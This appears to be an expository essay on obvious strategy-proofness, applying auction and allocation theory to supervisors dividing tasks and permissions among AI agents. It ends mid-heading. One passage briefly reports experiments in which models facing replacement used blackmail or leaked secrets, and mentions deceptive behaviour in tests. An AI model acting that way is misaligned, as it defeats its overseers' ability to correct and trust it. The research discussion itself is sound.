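# Obvious strategy-proofness as a test for dividing tasks and permissions among AI agents

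## Assigning tasks and permissions from reports that cannot be checked

Obvious strategy-proofness is a property of some procedures for dividing goods or duties among parties who each know something the divider does not. Under such a procedure, every participant does best by answering honestly and can see this without working out what the others might do. Li (2017) proposed the criterion in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, with auctions and similar procedures among people in mind. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will produce it when participants act in their own interest. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares this to designing algorithms or protocols, except that the parties running the protocol have preferences of their own.

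One principal (the person, firm or controlling program that decides who gets what) has different tasks or permissions to divide among several agents. Each agent has preferences about them that the principal cannot observe. The principal can ask the agents what they prefer but cannot check their answers.

Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, gives the example of a hospital that wants a better way to allocate cases to doctors. The hospital has an estimate of how well each doctor performs on each kind of case. It does not know which cases each doctor would rather avoid, and doctors who expect a worse caseload will resist the change. In the model, each agent privately knows how much of a burden each kind of task is, and its workload is the sum of the burdens of all its tasks. Suppose a routine case is a burden of 2 for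 a certain doctor and an emergency is a burden of 5. Three routine cases and one emergency then make a workload of 11. The hospital can count the cases, but only the doctor knows the burden of each. The hospital can take these burdens into account only by letting the doctor's reports affect the assignment, and to that extent it stops assigning cases purely on performance.

Every task in that model is a burden, so each agent prefers fewer. Agents usually prefer more permissions, because an agent with access to a database or a payment tool can do more than one without it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that AI agents on sensitive jobs receive access only for the duration of the task, limited as narrowly as read-only rights to particular rows. In its framework, the grant depends on the risk of the task and the agent's record, not on the agent's preferences.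 Treating permissions as goods that agents compete for extends the economics. It makes sense when the principal will not give every agent every permission, for instance because only one agent at a time may write to a production database.

### Why the problem arises among AI agents

The economics carries over with little change to AI agents whose owners pay to run them. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers an orchestrator, a program that assigns the steps of a larger job to competing providers of language models. A provider's cost per unit of work varies with its hardware load, electricity prices and local demand, and only the provider knows it. If the orchestrator pays providers whatever they bid, they have a reason to bid above cost. The paper's solution is to collect all the cost reports at once,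 then set assignments and payments so that each provider does best by reporting its true cost, whatever the others report.

The case is less clear inside a single system. In a typical multi-agent set-up, a supervisor agent splits a job into subtasks, hands them to specialised agents and combines their results. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists have studied this arrangement for decades as the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates to another that knows more and may want something different.

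There is a good case that sub-agents know more than their supervisor. Each sub-agent works within its own context window, the limited text that a language model can take into account, and the supervisor does not automatically see what is in it. Nobody can reliably infer a model's intentions from its parameters, and the supervisor sees only part of a sub-agent's reasoning trace, or none of it. The supervisor could demand every tool call and every retrieved document, but it would then have to process them all, and delegation would save very little.

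The claim that agents want something different is shakier. Rauba and colleagues rely on simulated experiments in which models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and some used blackmail or leaked secrets. Blackmail under threat of replacement differs considerably from preferring one subtask to another. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models are not rational actors by arguing that developers train them to optimise an objective, so utility maximisation may fit them better than it fits people. But an objective used in training need not become a preference about which task comes next.

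Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious. They note that models have behaved deceptively in controlled tests, but write that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users. They expect this to change once agents act for different people and organisations whose objectives the delegator does not know.

Economists call the problem adverse selection when an agent has information before the assignment that the principal lacks, such as its costs, and moral hazard when the agent later acts in ways the principal can't observe, such as slacking. Honest reporting solves only adverse selection, because an agent can report its costs truthfully and then do the work badly.

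### Mechanisms, types and honest reports

A mechanism is the set of rules that specify whom the principal asks, what it asks them, in which order, and how the answers determine the assignment and any payments. An agent's type is what it privately knows about its own preferences or costs. A report is a statement about that type, which may be true or false. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every point where it might have to act, for each type it might have.

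A strategy is dominant if it serves the agent at least as well as any other, whatever the other agents do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is dominant for every agent. In symbols, write $t_i$ for agent $i$'s true type, $r_i$ for any other report it could make, $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else, $f$ for the rule that turns reports into an outcome (payments included), and $u_i$ for the agent's utility. Strategy-proofness then requires

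$$u_i(f(t_i, r_{-i}), t_i) \geq u_i(f(r_i, r_{-i}), t_i)$$

for every agent, every true type, every false report and every combination of reports from the others.

Simple rules fail this test. Suppose the principal has one attractive task and gives it, free of charge, to whichever agent claims to value it most. Agent A values it at 6 and agent B at 9. If both are honest, B gets the task, as the principal wanted. But A can get it by claiming 100, and B can then claim 101. Each agent gains from naming a larger number than the other, so the numbers soon carry no information about who values the task. With an unpleasant task, agents exaggerate their costs instead. Suppose the task goes to the agent that claims the lowest cost, and A's cost is 4 and B's is 7. A can avoid the task by claiming 50, which leaves it to B.

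Nisan discusses the free-of-charge rule and then the natural fix, which is to make the winner pay its bid. Agents can still gain by bidding dishonestly. If B bids its true value of 9, it wins the task but gains nothing, because it pays exactly what the task is worth to it. B would do better to bid just above 6, but it would need to know that A's value was 6. The second-price auction solves this problem by having the highest bidder win but pay the second-highest bid. Under honest bidding, B wins, pays 6 and gains 3. If A instead bids 100, it wins but pays 9 for a task it values at 6, leaving it 3 worse off than if it had bid honestly.

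Some current systems for language models come close to the rule without payments. *Agora* (2026) allocates tasks among language-model agents. It collects each eligible agent's reported confidence on each piece of work, calibrates it, subtracts a penalty for expense and delay, and picks a winner from the resulting scores. Reporting higher confidence helps an agent win, which does no harm while agents are indifferent to winning. But an agent that wanted the work would have the same reason to inflate its confidence as A had to say 100, and a calibration fitted to honest mistakes may not correct for deliberate exaggeration.

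Economists often settle for a weaker standard than strategy-proofness, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty need only be best on average, given the likely types of the others. Using the weaker standard does not always increase profit. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a principal who assigns work to agents with private costs and chances of success, and who cannot see whether the chosen agent makes an effort. With one task, the agent's incentives depend only on the ratio of cost to success probability. For example, an agent with a cost of 0.2 and an even chance of success needs a payment of at least 0.4 on success to make effort worthwhile. With one task, the principal's best profit is the same under both standards.

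This no longer works when there are several different tasks, because each agent then has one such ratio for each task. An agent type with a low cost for one task may have a high cost for another, so types can't be ranked on a single scale from low cost to high cost. Bollini and colleagues construct a case with two agents, two tasks and two types per agent in which no best mechanism exists even under the weaker standard, because the principal can always earn slightly more by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for success in them.

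### Asking all at once or step by step

The principal can collect information in two broad ways. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its whole type at once, for example by ranking all the available tasks. In a step-by-step mechanism, the principal asks the agents smaller questions in some order, and later questions may depend on earlier answers.

If the principal requires only strategy-proofness, it can achieve as much by asking agents directly for their types as by using a step-by-step mechanism. This is the revelation principle. Given any step-by-step mechanism in which every agent has a dominant strategy, the principal can instead ask each agent for its type and play that agent's dominant strategy on its behalf. The outcome is the same, and an agent cannot gain by lying about its type, because the principal would then play a strategy that is no better for it. Nisan adds that several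 rounds of questions may still save communication or computation.

The proof assumes that agents will find their dominant strategy equally well in either format, but people do not. Suppose agents are to receive one item each, in random order, each getting its favourite among those left. The principal can let them pick in turn, or it can collect complete rankings beforehand and make the same picks for them. Li tested both formats in a laboratory experiment with four players and four items. When players picked in turn, 93 percent of games ended in the outcome that honest play would produce, compared with 64 percent when they submitted rankings. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, acknowledges that some economists attribute part of the gap to loss aversion rather than mistakes.

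### When honesty is best and agents do not see it

The same survey also collects evidence from outside the laboratory. The National Resident Matching Program places American medical graduates in their first jobs. Its present algorithm is strategy-proof for nearly all practical purposes, since an applicant has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking. The programme tells applicants to rank jobs in their true order, but 17 percent of applicants who were asked said they had not. In an experiment with the same algorithm and money at stake, 23 percent of the participants, all medical students who had just been through the match, submitted false rankings. In Hungary and Israel, some applicants to degree programmes ranked a place without a scholarship above the identical place with one, which is hard to explain except as a mistake.

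In the second-price auction, A values the task at 6 but might think of bidding 10. It does not know B's bid, so it has to consider each possibility. If B bids less than 6, A wins at the same price with either bid. If B bids more than 10, A loses with either. If B bids between 6 and 10, bidding 10 makes A win, but at a price above what the task is worth to it. So bidding 10 never helps. To see this, A must compare its two bids separately for each possible bid by B, which economists call contingent reasoning. An agent that does not reason this way will notice only that a higher bid wins more often.

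Li describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin had people play thirty rounds of either this sealed-bid auction or an ascending one, where the price rises and bidders drop out. In both formats the price should end at the second-highest value. It did in 76 percent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 percent of the sealed-bid ones, and thirty rounds of practice did not fix this.

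Telling participants that honesty is best only partly solves the problem, because those who cannot check the claim have some reason to doubt it. The medical match once gave this assurance about an earlier algorithm, and Google made a similar claim about its advertising auctions. Both claims were false. Obvious strategy-proofness is meant for this situation. Roughly, it requires that the worst result of honesty be no worse than the best result of departing from it, so participants don't need to compare the two case by case.

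### Four assumptions

Most of this theory is about doctors, students and bidders. Applying it to AI agents requires four assumptions, each of which may be false.

1. The agent has a stable preference. If its ranking of tasks shifts with the wording of the question, there is no fixed type for a report to match. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) does without machine preferences altogether: a machine in its model is a worker whose type the principal already knows. An AI agent's report may also be an estimate of its own ability, with no wish behind it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats bids from language models as self-assessments, warns that models often overrate themselves, and recommends weighing in their track record. Incentives for honesty do nothing for an agent that is sincerely wrong.

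2. The preference concerns only the agent's own assignment. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model a doctor's workload counts that doctor's cases and nobody else's. Much depends on this restriction. Suppose there are no payments, at least three outcomes are possible, and agents may rank whole outcomes in any way at all. Then the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nisan proves, leaves dictatorship as the only strategy-proof rule: one agent's ranking settles everything. Agents that care who else gets a task, perhaps because they serve the same owner, move the problem back towards that result.

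3. The agent can see which choice is best. The evidence that people often cannot is strong. It does not transfer automatically, since a language model can write out a case-by-case comparison in seconds if it thinks to try, and may equally well answer from habit without making one.

4. The interaction ends with the assignment. Li states this openly: once the mechanism has finished, agents cannot pay each other, and "agent 2 cannot throw a brick through agent 1's window." Later moves of that kind often destroy dominant strategies. AI agents are likely to meet the same principal again, and in the markets that Tomašev and colleagues envisage they carry a reputation from one job to the next. An agent can improve its reputation there by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, so the task it asks for today may be the one that looks best on its record, whatever it would have preferred in a single round.

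## What makes an honest report obviously the best choice

In a second-price auction, an agent can establish that honest bidding is best only by going through the others' possible bids one by one. Li's criterion separates procedures that require this from those that don't, and it can classify two auctions differently even when economists normally treat them as equivalent.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and considers bidding 11 in the sealed second-price auction. If it bids 11 and the best rival bid is 2, it wins, pays 2 and gains 8. If it bids 10 and a rival bids 12, it loses and gains nothing. The auction fails the test because bidding 11 can turn out better against one rival bid than bidding 10 does against another.

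The comparison uses two different rival bids, 2 and 12. Against any single rival bid, bidding 11 never does better than bidding 10, so honesty is dominant. But holding the rival's bid fixed is contingent reasoning, and the test is whether an agent can see that honesty is best without it.

In a clock auction for the same item, the price starts at 1 and rises in steps of 1. At each price, the auctioneer asks each remaining bidder in turn to either agree to pay it or leave for good. When only one bidder remains, it buys at the last price it agreed to.

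Suppose the price has reached 6. If the bidder leaves now, it gets 0 for certain. If it stays and plans to leave once the price passes 10, it will either win at a price between 6 and 10 or lose and pay nothing. The worst it can get is 0, so staying is never worse than leaving now. At a price of 11, leaving gives 0 and staying can only give 0 or a loss, so leaving is never worse than staying. The bidder can therefore choose well at any price without thinking about its rivals.

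### The formal definition

Li describes a procedure as a game tree. A history is everything that has happened up to some point in the tree. An information set is a group of histories that an agent cannot tell apart when it has to move. In the sealed auction, a bidder has one information set, because it bids once without knowing the other bids. In the clock auction, it has a new information set each time the auctioneer asks whether it will stay in.

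The earliest point of departure between two strategies is an information set that the agent could reach by following either one, and where they prescribe different actions. For example, "stay up to 10" and "stay up to 7" first differ when the price reaches 8. They also prescribe different actions at 9, but a bidder following "stay up to 7" has left by then, so 9 is not an earliest point of departure. "Stay up to 10" and "stay up to 13" first differ at 11.

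Write $s_i$ for the honest strategy of an agent with type $t_i$, $s_i'$ for any other strategy, and $I$ for an information set where the two first part. Write $h$ for a history in $I$, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of the other agents, and $c$ for the results of any random draws. Honesty is obviously dominant if, for every $s_i'$ and every such $I$,

$$\min_{h,\, s_{-i},\, c} u_i(h, s_i, s_{-i}, c;\, t_i) \;\geq\; \max_{h,\, s_{-i},\, c} u_i(h, s_i', s_{-i}, c;\, t_i).$$

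Honesty is an obviously dominant strategy if, at any point where the agent could first depart from it, the worst that can happen if the agent stays honest is at least as good as the best that can happen if it departs. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every type of every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

Ordinary dominance has the same $s_{-i}$ on both sides of its inequality, so it compares the two strategies against the same behaviour by the other agents. Obvious dominance takes a minimum on one side and a maximum on the other, and the other agents may behave differently in each. Every OSP mechanism is therefore strategy-proof, but many strategy-proof mechanisms are not OSP.

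The definition is also stricter about chance, because it treats random draws like moves by an opponent, while ordinary dominance averages over them. Suppose a principal offers an agent either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of getting the same item. The worst result of choosing the 90 percent chance is getting nothing, and the best result of choosing the 10 percent chance is getting the item. If the draw counts as a move in the game, choosing the 90 percent chance therefore fails the test, even though it is clearly better. Li's framework can avoid this by treating a public lottery at the end as an outcome in itself, if the agents can verify the draw.

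The comparison starts at the point of departure, so the format of a mechanism matters. If a principal asked every bidder for its value and then ran the clock on their behalf, the clock auction would become a sealed auction, which is strategy-proof but not OSP. The revelation principle therefore does not carry over, and a principal that wants obvious honesty cannot just collect everyone's type at the start. It can, however, show each agent what the others have done so far. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, prove that if a mechanism with hidden moves is OSP, the same mechanism with every move made public is OSP too. An agent that knows more about the past has fewer possible results to consider, so the worst result of honesty cannot get worse and the best result of deviating cannot get better.

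OSP also gives some protection against groups. Li proves that no group of agents can make every member strictly better off by departing from honesty together. If some group could, then at the point where its first member departs, one possible result of departing would be strictly better for that member than one possible result of staying honest. The definition of OSP rules this out.

The protection covers only collusion in which every member gains. Suppose the bidder with value 10 faces a single rival with value 8. If both are honest, the higher bidder pays about 8. If the rival leaves at the start, the higher bidder pays about 1, but the rival gains nothing, so it has no reason to help unless the winner can pay it afterwards.

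### What an agent can recognise without comparing cases

Li proves two theorems that characterize OSP. One concerns an agent that knows which results could follow each of its choices but not how those results depend on what the other agents do. Such an agent cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, because any given bid has the same possible results in both. The bidder either wins and pays no more than its bid, or loses and pays nothing.

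The difference matters because overbidding can be profitable in a third-price auction. Suppose the bidder with value 10 faces rival bids of 10.50 and 2. A bid of 10 loses, while a bid of 11 wins at a price of 2, for a gain of 8. In the second-price auction, no set of rival bids could make a bid of 10 lose and a bid of 11 win at 2. An agent that does not know which auction it is in therefore has no grounds for ruling out a bid of 11.

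Li calls two mechanisms indistinguishable to an agent if the agent could face the same sequences of questions and give the same answers in both, with the same possible outcomes after each sequence. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant in a mechanism exactly when it is dominant, in the ordinary sense, in every mechanism the agent cannot distinguish from it. Every mechanism that looks like the clock auction to a bidder has the same rising prices and free exit, so staying in until the price reaches 10 is best in all of them, whatever rule the auctioneer uses to decide when to stop.

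Many theories of imperfect reasoning in games assume that players understand the rules but misjudge each other. These theories predict almost no mistakes in strategy-proof mechanisms, where honesty is best however others behave. Li's agent instead misunderstands the rules. Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, reach the same criterion from a theory of individual choice. They weaken expected utility theory to allow for people who cannot reason case by case. A strategy is obviously dominant exactly when, at every information set the agent can reach, every preference that fits the weakened theory favours following it over deviating.

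In practice, the theorem lets the principal leave out most of the rules when it describes the mechanism. Li's survey gives the example of a 2017 auction in which the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up broadcast rights. The Commission offered each station a price, which fell from round to round. A station could quit at any time and keep its rights. To decide which stations could stay on air without interfering with each other, the Commission had to solve a problem on a network with up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million links. Most bidders did not have the computing power to check its algorithms, but they did not need it, because a station did best to continue while the offer was above the value of staying on air and to quit once the offer fell below that value.

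An AI agent may be in the same position because its prompt describes only its own side of the procedure. Li's theorem covers this case, though it was not written for it, because the theorem depends on what the agent knows and not on why it knows so little. The theorem is less useful for a language model that has the full rules of a simple auction, because the model may be able to make the case-by-case comparison itself.

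### What a principal can promise each agent separately

The other theorem is about trust. Mechanism design usually assumes that the principal can commit to a complete set of rules, including the parts that no agent sees. In a sealed auction, for instance, bidders have to trust the auctioneer to apply the pricing rule correctly to bids they never see.

Li considers a principal with less power to commit. The principal talks to the agents privately, one at a time. It sends an agent a question with a list of permitted answers, receives a reply, and then either asks another question or announces the outcome. It can promise each agent only things about that agent's own exchange, such as which questions it may ask and which outcomes may follow which answers. The agent must be able to notice if the principal breaks a promise. Li calls these promises bilateral commitments. The principal must keep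 all of them at once, so it cannot extract information with a promise it means to break.

Honesty must then be best for each agent whatever the other agents do, and whatever the principal does within its promise to that agent. By the theorem, a principal can produce an assignment rule (which determines who gets what for each combination of types) under these conditions exactly when some OSP mechanism produces it. This follows from the theorem about recognition. A promise about one agent's exchange leaves the principal free to run any mechanism that looks the same to that agent, so honesty must be best in all of them.

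Suppose the bidder with value 10 bids honestly in the sealed auction and the highest rival bid is 2. The auctioneer opens the bids, invents a rival bid of 9.90 and charges 9.90. The bidder sees nothing wrong, because it won and paid less than its bid. The only promise about the price that it could check is that it will never pay more than it bid. If that were its only guarantee, it would do better to bid below 10.

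In the clock auction, the auctioneer can promise the bidder that the price will only rise, that the bidder may leave at any time for free, and that if the bidder wins, it will pay the last price it agreed to. The bidder can check these promises against its own exchange with the auctioneer. Staying in until the price reaches 10 is then its best choice, even if some of the rivals do not exist.

Li was thinking of internet auctions, where bidders may be unable to verify that the other bidders exist, let alone what they did. AI agents under a common supervisor are often in the same position, since each sees the messages addressed to it but not the others' reports. The theorem extends to them if each agent keeps a record of its own exchange with the supervisor. An OSP mechanism then gives the agent a reason to be honest that it can check against this record, without having to trust that the supervisor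 collected the other reports correctly or applied the stated rule to them. This matters more when the supervisor is a language model, which may misapply a rule without anyone intending to cheat.

Noticing a broken promise is of little use to an agent that cannot act on it. An agent run by an outside firm can report the breach to its owner, who can demand payment or stop supplying the principal. A sub-agent inside one company's system may have nobody to complain to. An agent also cannot check how the principal treated the others, including whether the task went to the agent with the lowest cost and in what order the principal approached them.

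The theorem also leaves open whether the principal would gain by cheating undetected. Economists call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules even when it could cheat in this way. The definition appears in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), which builds on work by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li. They showed that only one single-round auction is both truthful and revenue-maximising, and that this auction is not credible.

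In the sealed auction, the auctioneer can invent a bid of 9.90 without risking the sale, because it has already seen the bid of 10. In the clock auction, it doesn't know at what price the bidder will leave. If it invents a rival to push the price from 3 to 9, it gains 6, but if it pushes the price to 11, the bidder leaves and the item stays unsold. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) studies sellers who also have private information. In that setting, the ascending auction can still be both credible and revenue-maximising, but sealed auctions cannot.

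Cryptography offers another way to bind the auctioneer. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions* constructs a truthful, revenue-maximising, two-round auction in which the auctioneer cannot profit from cheating without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. Software agents could presumably run such a protocol more easily than people. But it deals only with trust in the auctioneer, and can still leave bidders to work out why honesty is best.

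### How far ahead the agent must plan

Li's definition considers the worst case over everything the other agents might do, but it treats the agent's own later moves as fixed. At a price of 6, the bidder compares leaving now with staying *and then leaving once the price passes 10*. If the bidder can't be sure it will leave then, the comparison no longer holds.

An obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to find. Suppose White can force a win from some chess position. The worst result of playing the winning strategy is a win, and no departure from it can lead to anything better, so the strategy is obviously dominant. Strong players still miss forced wins, because finding one can mean planning many moves ahead.

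Allocation procedures can have the same problem. Pycia and Troyan construct one with two agents and 100 objects, in which the agents take turns either accepting an object on offer or passing. Suppose an agent likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and is first offered object 1. Passing is obviously dominant, because the rules guarantee that the agent will end up with something at least as good as object 1. But the agent may have to pass dozens of times before it gets another chance at either object.

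To rule out such cases, Pycia and Troyan limit how many of its own later moves an agent can plan. The moves it can plan form its planning horizon. An action passes their test if the worst result of following the plan is at least as good as the best result of any other action now. The worst case now covers the agent's own moves beyond the horizon as well as the moves of others. They single out three horizons:

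- If the agent can plan all its later moves, the test is the same as Li's, so mechanisms that pass are OSP.
- If it can plan only its next move after the present one, mechanisms that pass are one-step simple.
- If it cannot plan any later move, mechanisms that pass are strongly obviously strategy-proof, or strongly OSP.

For the bidder with value 10 in the clock auction at a price of 6, the comparison looks like this:

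| Standard | Plan if it stays now | Worst result of staying | Result of leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSP | Leave once the price passes 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step simplicity | Leave at the next opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Strong OSP | None | A loss, such as 15 if it wins at 25 | 0 |

Under one-step simplicity, the bidder plans only one step ahead. When the price is 6, it considers staying in now and leaving at 7. At worst it gets 0, the same as if it left immediately, and it might win at 6 and gain 4, so it stays. At 7 it reasons the same way and plans to leave at 8. It keeps revising its plan until the price passes 10, so it bids exactly as it would have with a complete plan.

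Staying is risky for an agent without a plan, since it could agree to 6, forget to leave, win at 25 and lose 15. Leaving at 6 is not obviously right either, since staying might have won the item at 6 for a gain of 4. Neither action is obviously best, so the clock auction is generally not strongly OSP.

A single choice from a fixed menu passes all three tests. If a seller offers the item at 6, take it or leave it, the bidder gains 4 by accepting and 0 by refusing. It has no later move to forget, and the other bidders can't affect either payoff. Random priority, in which agents pick permissions one after another in random order, also passes because each agent makes a single choice from those still available.

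Pycia and Troyan prove that every strongly OSP mechanism is essentially one in which each agent chooses at most once, from a menu that may depend on earlier choices. If the menu has three or more options, the agent gets the one it picks. If it has only two, the result may still depend on other agents, but the agent can safely name the option it prefers.

Shortening the horizon can reduce the number of assignment rules a principal can carry out. Suppose a seller offers the item at a price of 6, first to a bidder who values it at 7. That bidder accepts, so another bidder who values it at 10 gets nothing, though the clock auction would have given that second bidder the item. When at least two bidders can each have any of three or more values, no strongly OSP mechanism always gives the item to whoever values it most. But where money changes hands and each agent either gets the item or does not,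 one-step simple mechanisms can carry out every assignment rule that OSP mechanisms can.

A short horizon also shortens the instructions. To show that staying is safe in the clock auction, the principal only needs to tell the bidder that if it agrees to 6, it will either buy at 6 or get another chance to leave for free. The principal could put this sentence in the prompt at each step, and the agent would need to remember only its own value from earlier steps.

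*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) interprets the horizon as the agent's confidence that it will carry out its own plans. For AI agents, this confidence depends partly on how the system works. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) applies the scale to software agents. In its account, OSP suits agents that start with all their data and need not retrain, while strong OSP suits agents that must retrain after each move and so cannot predict what they will do next. The same reasoning applies to a language model if the system clears its context between calls or replaces it with a different model halfway through. Learning agents that make mistakes at later moves raise a related problem.

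The principal often decides what its agents remember from one call to the next, so it may know their horizon and could adapt the mechanism to it. Active systems theory, which developed in parallel with mechanism design, has taken this approach since the 1980s, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026). In this theory, the agent maximises a weighted sum of its payoffs within its horizon, and the principal fits plans and incentives to that horizon. Pycia and Troyan make the stricter demand that the recommended action be best whatever happens beyond the horizon.

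### Strategic simplicity and better explanations

Some economists think even strategy-proofness is too strict, and look for a weaker standard that still keeps the agent's problem manageable. Börgers and Li (2018) propose one in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (this is Jiangtao Li, not Shengwu Li). They call a mechanism strategically simple if each agent can find its best choice using only a belief about what the others want and certainty that the others are rational. The agent never has to consider what the others believe about it.

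A seller has a cost of 3, and a buyer values the item at 10. If trade must be voluntary and the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays, the only strategy-proof mechanisms are prices fixed in advance. A fixed price of 12 prevents the trade, although the item is worth 7 more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Börgers and Li suggest making the price a cap, which the seller may lower. If the seller thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be 10 or 14, asking 12 earns it 9 half the time, or 4.5 on average. Asking 10 earns it 7 for certain, so it lowers the price and the trade goes through.

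The buyer's choice is easy, since it should accept any price up to its value. The seller has to think about what the buyer wants, but not about what the buyer believes. If both sides instead named a price simultaneously and split the difference, the seller would have to guess the buyer's offer, which depends on what the buyer thinks about the seller's cost, and so on.

Strategic simplicity admits more mechanisms than strategy-proofness, because every strategy-proof mechanism is strategically simple, and OSP admits fewer. Börgers and Li raise the obvious objection that people who miss dominant strategies that are not obvious may not manage this kind of reasoning either. They answer that the organiser can explain the reasoning simply and persuasively, even if participants would not find it alone. Strategic simplicity has a further drawback for a principal that wants to learn the agents' types.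 When the seller asks for 10, the principal learns only what the seller found best to ask, given a belief that may be wrong, and does not learn that the seller's cost is 3.

If explanation works that well, a principal might keep the sealed auction and describe it better. The principal could present the rules as a menu, telling the bidder that the highest rival bid sets a price and that the bidder will get the item at that price if its own bid is higher. The bid then works as an instruction to buy at any price up to that amount, which makes it easier to see why the bid should state the true value. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) points out that every strategy-proof matching mechanism has a menu description, though the most general way of writing one runs the whole mechanism many times and is hard to follow. The principal could also describe the sealed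 auction as a clock auction in which a proxy bids for the agent. Pycia and Troyan (2016), in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, remark that such descriptions make a direct mechanism simpler to play.

Explanations can help language models too. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), an explanation laid out as a payoff tree roughly halved the models' average error in sealed bids. But explanations do not always persuade people. Li mentions that the organisers of a match for psychology degrees in Israel provided a lecture showing that their mechanism was strategy-proof, and some applicants were clearly not convinced.

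Whether a mechanism is OSP depends on who moves when and what they know. An explanation changes neither, so a better one does not make a mechanism OSP. A clear description of the sealed auction can spare the bidder the case-by-case comparison, but the bidder must still trust that the price came from a real rival and that the auctioneer did not set it after opening the bids.

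## Giving out permissions without payments

A single choice from a fixed menu is strongly OSP. How much a principal can do with such menus depends on whether agents compete for the permission. Many agents can search the web or read the same documentation at once, but write access to a production database may be limited to one agent.

### Permissions that several agents can hold

When agents do not compete for a permission, the principal can write a separate menu for each agent in advance, based on what it knows about the agent's job and track record. For example, it might offer a research agent either customer records without internet access or internet access without customer records. The agent gets what it picks, whatever the other agents do, so the procedure is OSP. The menu must not depend on what the agent has said it wants. If an agent gets a shorter menu for saying it wants both, it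 has a reason to hide that.

Agents compete indirectly if the principal caps the total risk it will accept. Suppose it scores the risk of file deletion at 6 points, payments at 5, web browsing at 3 and email at 2, allows 10 points in all, and lets each agent hold one permission. The agents choose in turn from whatever the cap still allows. If A takes file deletion, 4 points remain, so B can have browsing or email but not payments. If B then takes browsing, 1 point remains and C gets nothing.

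The principal can prevent this by holding back 2 points for each agent who hasn't chosen yet. A can still take file deletion, but B can then choose only email, and C gets email too. Both versions are OSP because the principal settles each agent's menu before that agent chooses. Pycia and Troyan call procedures of this kind curated dictatorships.

Asking all the agents for their requests at once and scaling them down to fit the cap would be quicker, but an agent that expects the principal to halve its request will ask for twice what it needs.

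Some permissions have a single setting for everybody, such as a common limit on requests per minute. Suppose each agent has an ideal limit and likes a limit less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. The principal can start low and raise the limit step by step until an agent objects. An agent whose ideal is 50 has no reason to object at 30, because if it stays silent, the worst outcome is that another agent objects and the limit stays at 30. This procedure adopts the lowest ideal and is OSP. Adopting the median ideal is also strategy-proof, but *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) shows that no procedure for doing so is OSP.

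### Choosing exclusive permissions in turn

The simplest rule for exclusive permissions is serial dictatorship, in which agents choose one after another from what is left. Most of the theory concerns people, but *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair* (Pycia and Troyan, 2024) includes time slots on a common machine among its examples, and such a slot is close to an exclusive permission for an AI agent.

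Suppose three agents can each hold one of three permissions, with these values in hours of work saved:

| Agent | Browser | GPU quota | Database access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If they choose in the order A, B, C, then A takes the browser, B takes the GPU quota and C gets the database, for a total of 13. Giving the browser to B and the GPU quota to A would produce the best total, 20, because A would lose only 1 and B would gain 8. But A has no reason to give up the browser, and its choice shows that it prefers the browser but not by how much.

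The order B, A, C would give the best total. The other four orders give 12, 12, 12 and 5, so a random order gives about 12.3 on average. All six assignments are Pareto efficient, because the agents rank the permissions identically and any change that helps one agent hurts another. Pareto efficiency therefore guarantees very little when agents want the same things.

A principal with its own estimate of how much B needs the browser can put B first in the queue. It can't safely ask B, because every agent would claim an urgent need if that moved it up.

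Serial dictatorship stops being OSP if the principal collects full rankings from all three agents at once and makes the choices for them in the order A, B, C. If B honestly ranks the browser first, its worst result is the GPU quota, worth 2 to B, because A may take the browser. If B falsely ranks the GPU quota first and the browser second, its best result is the browser, worth 10, because A may take the GPU quota.

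As in the sealed auction, the lie never helps, but B has to hold A's choice fixed to see this. If B chooses after A has finished, it can see whether the browser is still there. A doesn't have B's problem in either format, because it goes first and always gets its first choice. If the principal draws the order only after collecting the rankings, every agent has the same problem as B.

Agents that need several permissions should choose their whole set in one turn. Picking one permission per round gives them a reason not to pick their favourites first, even though it might seem fairer. Suppose A shares the three permissions with a single rival that values the GPU quota at 10, the database at 2 and the browser at 1, and A picks first and third. If A starts with its favourite, the browser, the rival takes the GPU quota and A's permissions are worth 10 in total. If A starts with the GPU quota,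 the rival takes the database and A also gets the browser, for a total of 19. When agents choose whole sets, the principal must limit the size of each set, or the first agent will take everything it has a use for.

### Why random priority has no rivals

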